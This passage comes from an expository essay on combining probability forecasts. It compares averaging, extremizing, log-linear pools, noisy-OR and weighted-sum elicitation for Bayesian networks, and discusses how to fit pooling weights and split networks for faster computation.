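The evidence so far suggests that groups of language models gain less from extremizing than groups of people do. But no test here used the same procedure and questions for both, and the models differ from people in calibration and in how much information they share.

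### How people combine forecasts

People also follow rules when they combine forecasts, even if they don't state those rules. Mislavsky and Gaertig found in 2022 that people tend to average numerical forecasts, so they stay near 60% when two advisers both say 60%. But when two advisers both say "likely", people tend to conclude that the event is "very likely", which is more confident than either adviser.

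Either response can be right. If the advisers read the same report, 60% is correct. If the base rate is one half and their evidence is conditionally independent, 69% is correct, as in the earlier Montevideo example. But knowing whether the advisers used numbers or words doesn't help determine whether they read the same report.

People may treat two forecasts of "likely" as two votes for the same side, but two identical numbers as two measurements of the same quantity. Whatever the cause, an analyst who receives "60%" from two separate sources may need a reminder that a combined probability other than 60% can also be reasonable.

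### Why fitted factors do not transfer well

The degree of overlap in the sources' information explains much of the pattern in these tests. Products and extremized averages did best where simulated sources had separate information, and plain averages did better where forecasters had nearly the same information. But the fitted extremizing factor also depends on how confident the individual forecasts are, and the effects of overlap and confidence can cancel.

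Suppose the base rate is one half and two calibrated forecasters share some of their information, so the right weights on their log-odds sum to 1.5. If both then exaggerate, making all their log-odds 1.5 times too large, the right total falls to 1.5 / 1.5 = 1. Weights fitted to past data would then sum to 1 because the exaggeration cancels the effect of the forecasters' separate information, but someone might wrongly conclude that they share all their information. If both forecasters first corrected their exaggeration, the right total would again be 1.5.

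The language-model pair with the highest total, 1.58, illustrates the opposite case. Both are Llama models from Meta. With overlap alone, the total for such similar models would be close to 1, so the likelier explanation is that both hedged.

Data may also fail to determine the weights. Allard and colleagues repeated their second simulation with the three locations at different distances. A weight of 0.72 on each source and a weight of 1.87 on the nearest source alone gave the same Brier score, 0.1928. The three probabilities rose and fell together, so the data could not be used to separate the sources' contributions. The two sets of weights would give different pooled probabilities when the sources disagreed.

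Even on one site, the best adjustment can change over time. Sevilla's post *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* at first recommended taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of "yes" without rescaling the result. This pulls forecasts towards zero, which had worked on Metaculus because users there said "yes" too often. When Sevilla later repeated the test, the rule no longer beat the average of log-odds, and the post now carries a retraction. A commenter on the post found that mild extremizing also seemed to lose some of its advantage as the site's users became better calibrated.

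The post advises choosing a factor by checking what would have worked on past forecasts from the same community. That is sensible, but the check needs repeating, because forecasters who learn that they have been too cautious may adjust on their own, and the old factor would then overcorrect.

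## What each rule costs to specify, fit and compute

A full conditional probability table avoids the errors of every pooling rule because it has a separate entry for each combination of sources. People accept an inexact rule because they can rarely fill in such a table. Dagum and Galper consider an event with ten predictors, each with four possible values. The full table has 4¹⁰ rows, about a million, and they would like at least ten recorded cases per row, or ten million in all. Averaging two tables with five predictors each requires only 2 × 4⁵ = 2,048 rows. About ten thousand cases are then enough, since each case counts towards both tables. A monitor that recorded one case a minute would collect ten thousand in a week and ten million in 19 years.

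The original alarm example has the same problem on a small scale. A burglary and a riot coincide on one night in a hundred, so a record of 100 nights contains one such night on average. If it contains exactly one, the full table's estimate for that row is either 0 or 1, and its expected squared error is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The equal-weight average, with inputs estimated from about ten nights each, has an expected squared error of about 0.06. Most of that is bias, which more data cannot reduce, so the full table has the lower expected error after two such nights. With ten four-valued predictors, many rows of the full table might never get a case.

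### Counting the numbers

For a yes/no event with ten sources, the models need this many numbers:

| Model | Two-valued sources | Four-valued sources |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Average of two tables, five sources each | 65 | 2,049 |
| Weighted average of single-source probabilities | 29 | 49 |
| Log-linear pool with fitted weights | 31 | 51 |
| Multiplicative pool | 21 | 41 |
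| Noisy-OR with a leak | 11 | 31 |

The noisy-OR has one strength for each value of a cause other than "absent", plus the leak. The other single-source rules need the same number of parameters once redundant ones are removed. A weighted average needs only its value when every source is at its first setting and the amount that each other setting adds, which makes 11 or 31 numbers, as for the noisy-OR. A log-linear pool needs the same number, with the effects added to the log-odds. Saving numbers is therefore a reason to use a rule with a separate term for each source, but it doesn't favor averaging over multiplying.

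Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*, compare several ways to shrink a conditional probability table. In their example, from a network on cardiovascular disease, anxiety has three causes with two values each and one with three, so its full table has 24 rows. A model in which each cause acts through its own separate mechanism, as in a noisy-OR, needs at most 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 9 numbers. They also describe a "noisy average", in which each cause generates a value for the event, and the event takes the value from one cause chosen at random. This is the same as the equal-weight average, and it also needs nine numbers.

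Modellers can also merge several sources into an intermediate node. A well-known network for chest diseases, for example, merges tuberculosis and lung cancer into a node for having either one. Merging five of ten two-valued sources leaves 2⁶ = 64 rows, the same number as two tables of five sources each. The merged node can still interact with the other five sources, but the modeller has to find a sensible definition for it.

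Savings over a whole network are often smaller, because many of its tables are already small. Blomaard, Nane and Hanea (2025), in *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization*, cite a network for detecting swine fever in which noisy-ORs cut the number of parameters only from 470 to 348.

### Asking experts only about plausible cases

When data are scarce, experts have to supply the numbers. Das (2004), in *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks*, proposes a weighted average for this purpose. In the main example, an expert judges the efficiency of a small company from staff morale, staff training and managerial expertise. Each has five levels, so the full table has 125 rows. Das expects a bored or tired expert to fill them in inconsistently. Some rows also describe companies that are hard to imagine, such as one with very high morale, untrained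 staff and incompetent managers.

The weighted-sum algorithm avoids those rows:

1. For each level of each cause, the expert decides which levels of the other causes are most likely to accompany it. Das calls the result a compatible configuration.
2. The expert gives the probabilities of the outcomes for each compatible configuration.
3. The expert gives each cause a weight, with the weights summing to one. Each row of the table is then a weighted average of the answers for the levels in that row.

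This takes 15 answers instead of 125. If very high morale goes with very high training and expertise, and the same holds at every other level, the configurations coincide and five answers are enough.

Suppose the expert gives a company at the top level on all three causes an 80% chance of very high efficiency, and a company at the bottom level on all three an 80% chance of very low efficiency. For an unusual company at the top level on morale but the bottom level on the other two causes, a weight of 0.5 on morale and 0.25 on each of the others gives a 40% chance of very high efficiency, a 40% chance of very low efficiency and a 3% chance of average efficiency. Das thinks this describes a confusing case well. But an expert might reasonably expect such a company to be about average, and no weights could produce that result from these answers.

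Unlike a single-source probability, an answer about a compatible configuration fixes the other causes at their most likely levels. In the alarm with strongly dependent causes, a burglary usually comes with a riot, so the expert would answer 0.9 for both causes and 0 for neither. In the original alarm, a riot is unlikely even on the night of a burglary, so the expert would give 0.8 for a burglary only, 0.5 for a riot only and 0 for neither. Equal weights then give these results:

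| Case | True probability | Weighted sum, dependent causes | Weighted sum, independent causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary and riot | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Burglary only | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| Riot only | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean squared error over all nights | | 0.0013 | 0.021 |

With dependent causes, the algorithm is exact on 98% of nights, and its error is slightly below the ordinary average's 0.0014. With independent causes, it returns 0.4 for a burglary only, where the expert gave 0.8. Das does not recommend it for such causes, and argues that the noisy-OR suits Pearl's version of the alarm because people reason about burglaries and earthquakes separately.

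Nunes, Barbosa and colleagues point out in *Issues in the Probability Elicitation Process of Expert-Based Bayesian Networks* that Das does not explain what to do when an expert cannot choose a single compatible configuration. A later extension averages the answers over all plausible configurations. If it weighted each configuration by its probability, the average would again be the single-source probability.

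Nunes and colleagues also describe a rival method that multiplies the probabilities given each cause alone and rescales the products to sum to one. For a yes/no event, this method is Upco, which did worse than averaging on the original alarm.

#### How well the shortcuts reproduce full tables

Das had no independently built tables to compare against, and argued instead that the algorithm matches how experts think. People often start from a familiar case and adjust, so an expert's answer for an unfamiliar row should lie between the answers for familiar ones. To define "between", Das chose the simplest geometry for the set of probability distributions, a flat one in which straight lines consist of weighted averages. But the same family of geometries includes another flat one, in which straight lines consist of geometric pools, so simplicity does not determine which to use. An algorithm that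 matches how experts think may also reproduce their mistakes.

Later tests of the algorithm disagree. Baker and Mendes (2010), in *Assessing the Weighted Sum Algorithm for Automatic Generation of Probabilities*, ran two empirical studies and found that its estimates were highly accurate and that experts had to answer far fewer questions. But *Balancing the Elicitation Burden and the Richness of Expert Input* (Barons, Mascaro and Hanea, 2021) describes a 2013 comparison by Hansson and Sjökvist in which another method came closer to the tables of a battery-voltage network. That method's inputs, a typical distribution and a weighting factor for each level of each cause, resemble those of a log-linear pool. It probably also requires the most technical understanding from experts.

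Barons and colleagues tested a method called InterBeta. Experts supply the best and worst rows of a table, and the software fills in the rest by scoring each row between those two. The score is either an arithmetic or a geometric mean of values for the separate causes. Ten experts had each filled in a whole table for the abundance of pollinators, which depends on mite control, weather and environment. With a weight for each cause, the geometric mean came closer than the arithmetic mean to the expert's own table for seven of the ten. A geometric mean drops sharply if one value is near zero, which would suit pollinators if any one bad condition is enough to harm them.

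Blomaard and colleagues found that InterBeta with weights for the causes was the best of three such methods, but they did not test the weighted sum. In both studies of InterBeta, the researchers derived the inputs from the full tables, so the results show how closely the method can reproduce a table. Experts who supplied the inputs themselves might do worse.

### Fitting the weights

Dagum and Galper give two ways to fit the weights of an average. The Bayesian way starts with a probability distribution over possible weights. After each new case, they multiply the probability of each set of weights by the probability that the averaged model assigned to the case using those weights, then rescale so the distribution totals 1. Over many nights of the original alarm, the distribution would settle around a weight of 0.70 on burglary.

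Alternatively, they choose the weights that bring the averaged model closest to a full network, as measured by cross-entropy (now usually called Kullback–Leibler divergence):

cross-entropy = average of log(true probability / approximate probability)

Cross-entropy is averaged over all possible cases, weighted by their true probabilities, and is zero only if the two models are identical. If each node has its own weights, the cross-entropy is a sum with one term per node, so the modeller can fit the nodes one at a time. The best weight for the alarm is again 0.70, because minimising cross-entropy is the same as maximising the expected log-probability of the data. This weight gives a cross-entropy of 0.115 bits. The two causes together provide 0.387 bits of information about the alarm, so even the best weighted average loses 30% of it.

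To fit weights this way, the modeller needs the true joint probabilities of each node and its causes, which averaging was meant to make unnecessary. The method is therefore better suited to speeding up an existing network than to building a new one.

#### Why log-linear weights are harder to learn

The weights of a log-linear pool are harder to fit because of its normalising constant, the factor that makes the pooled probabilities sum to one. Neyman and Roughgarden measure a forecast by its logarithmic loss, the negative of its logarithmic score. Without the constant, this loss would be linear in the weights. But the constant depends on the weights, so a program has to recalculate it each time it tries new ones.

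Log-linear pools are also more sensitive to a single confident mistake. Suppose one expert gives an event a probability of 1/2, another gives it two in a billion, and the event happens. With equal weights, the average is 1/4 and its loss is 1.4. The log-linear pool gives about 0.00005, and its loss is 10. If the second expert had been more confident, the log-linear pool's loss would have been larger, while the average's would have stayed at 1.4.

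Neyman and Roughgarden show that no way of learning log-linear weights can guarantee good results against arbitrary experts. Their method, described earlier, therefore assumes calibrated experts, who very rarely assign a near-zero probability to the outcome that occurs. Even then, the upper bound on extra loss, compared with the best fixed weights, grows roughly as the square root of the number of forecasts. For linear pools, the bound can grow as slowly as the logarithm of that number.

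Even plentiful data may not determine the weights. Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling*, study experts who each give a whole distribution for one unknown quantity, such as the probability that a component survives. Different weights can then give the same pool. For example, a log-linear pool of beta distributions takes the weighted average of their parameters. If three experts report (2, 2), (4, 4) and (6, 6), the pool is the same whether the middle expert gets all the weight or the other two get half each.

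In one of Carvalho and colleagues' simulations, three experts expected success rates of 10%, 50% and 90%, and half of all trials succeeded. The experts' weights remained very uncertain even after 10,000 trials. More trials give a more precise estimate of the success rate, but the experts are still judged on only that one quantity. A record of many different events provides more information for estimating the weights.

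Uncertainty about the weight does not always matter. Carvalho and colleagues also combined the output of a population model for bowhead whales with separate prior knowledge about the population. The 95% interval for the weight ran from 0.02 to 0.91, but the estimates for the whales barely depended on the weight's value.

Choosing weights without data can be worse. When four experts assessed the survival of a component, maximising the pool's entropy gave all the weight to the vaguest expert, who expected 70% to survive, whereas nine out of ten survived in the experiment.

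### Splitting a network

Averaging can also make computation in a network much faster. Dagum and Galper use Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's standard exact algorithm, which groups the nodes into overlapping clusters and stores a table for each. A node and all its causes must share a cluster, and the running time depends mainly on the largest table.

Their test case is AlarmX, part of a 37-node network for monitoring patients in intensive care. One node, x₃, has four causes. If every node had five values, the cluster containing x₃ and its causes would need a table of 5⁵ = 3,125 entries. Dagum and Galper replace the table for x₃ with a weighted average of two tables, A and B, each with two of the causes. The probability of any complete assignment of values is a product with one factor per node, so it splits into two parts:

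rest × [αA + (1 − α)B] = α × (rest × A) + (1 − α) × (rest × B)

Each part is a probability from a simpler network, in which x₃ has only two causes. The largest table in each has 5³ = 125 entries, so the total falls from 3,125 to 250. Each split doubles the number of networks, so splitting every suitable node would not always help. Three splits would turn AlarmX into eight networks, and twenty splits in a larger network would produce about a million. Dagum and Galper therefore split a node only if doing so shrinks the largest table.

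The best weight for AlarmX was 0.485, which gave a cross-entropy of 0.311. Dagum and Galper conclude that the averaged network is comparable to the full one. That is hard to judge from the cross-entropy alone, because it depends on how much information the four causes provide about x₃. A comparison with a simpler shortcut, such as dropping two of the causes, would have helped.

They also compared the probabilities of each node before any evidence. Only one node changed:

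| Value of x₁ | Full network | Averaged network |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.4444 | 0.4425 |
| Medium | 0.2723 | 0.2606 |
| High | 0.2834 | 0.2969 |

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Dagum and Galper calculated the two small tables from the full one, and any weighted average of such tables gives x₃ the correct overall probabilities. Doctors need probabilities that take a patient's measurements into account, and the paper reports no figures for those.

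#### Correcting the weights after evidence

To answer a question that involves evidence, Dagum and Galper calculate the answer in each smaller network and average the two with the original weights, α and 1 − α. Those weights are right for joint probabilities, such as the probability of a burglary and an alarm together. But after evidence, each network's weight also has to reflect how well that network predicted the evidence:

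new weight on network 1 = α × P₁(evidence) / [α × P₁(evidence) + (1 − α) × P₂(evidence)]

This is the same correction that Raiffa's result requires for pooled opinions. We can see its effect by splitting the original alarm into two equally weighted networks, one where only burglary affects the alarm and another where only riot does. The alarm has rung, there is a riot, and we want the probability of a burglary.

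| | Burglary network | Riot network |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the alarm and a riot | 0.126 × 0.1 = 0.0126 | 0.54 × 0.1 = 0.054 |
| Corrected weight | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Probability of a burglary, given both | 0.64 | 0.10 |

The corrected weights give 0.20, the same figure found earlier for the averaged model. The original weights give 0.37, which is also the value before we hear about the riot, so explaining away disappears.

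The correction adds almost no computation, because the standard algorithm can calculate the probability of the evidence in each network as it runs. The correction is unnecessary for predicting the alarm from news of a burglary or a riot, because both networks assign that news the same probability.

A noisy-OR splits in a similar way. The probability that the event happens is 1 minus a product with one factor per cause, so it needs no joint table of the causes. A log-linear pool does not split like this, because its normalising constant depends on all the sources together.

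### Mixtures and products in machine learning

Machine-learning practitioners make the same choice when they combine several models of the same data. A weighted average of the models' distributions is called a mixture, and a normalised product is called a product of experts. Geoffrey Hinton, who coined the second term, published a way to train such products in 2002 without calculating the normalising constant.

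A mixture is easy to sample using the lottery described earlier, and its weights already make the probabilities sum to one. A product usually has no such shortcut. Its normalising constant is a sum of three numbers when there are three possible outcomes, but a sum of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ numbers for black-and-white pictures with 1,000 pixels.

A product can have a smaller variance than any of its components. For example, multiplying two normal distributions, each with a variance of 4, gives a variance of 2. That is correct for two independent measurements with no other information, but too small if both components rest on the same measurement. A mixture's variance is the weighted average of its components' variances plus any variance from disagreement between their means, so it is never below the smallest component's variance.

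As with the two detectives who each cleared a suspect, a product over three outcomes can be sharper even if its exponents sum to one. In an example from Neyman and Roughgarden, this happens although neither expert rules anything out completely:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.04% | 49.98% | 49.98% |
| Second expert | 49.98% | 0.04% | 49.98% |
| Equal-weight average | 25% | 25% | 50% |
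| Log-linear pool, equal weights | 2.7% | 2.7% | 94.6% |

Products are sometimes no harder to compute than averages. Carvalho and colleagues show that a log-linear pool of distributions from certain standard families stays in the same family. For example, a log-linear pool of ten beta distributions is a single beta distribution with a known normalising constant, whereas a linear pool of them has ten components to store. They also prove that a log-linear pool of log-concave distributions, which have a single peak and include the normal, is always log-concave. A linear pool of two normal distributions with well-separated means is not log-concave, because it has two peaks.

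The choice also arises in models that take several types of input, such as text and pictures. If a caption mentions a dog and a blurred photograph shows a brown animal, a product of the two predictions concentrates on brown dogs. An equal-weight mixture draws half its samples from dogs of any colour and half from brown animals of any kind. But if the caption belongs to a different photograph and the animal is a brown horse, the product may give the right answer almost no probability, while the mixture still draws half its samples from brown animals, including horses.
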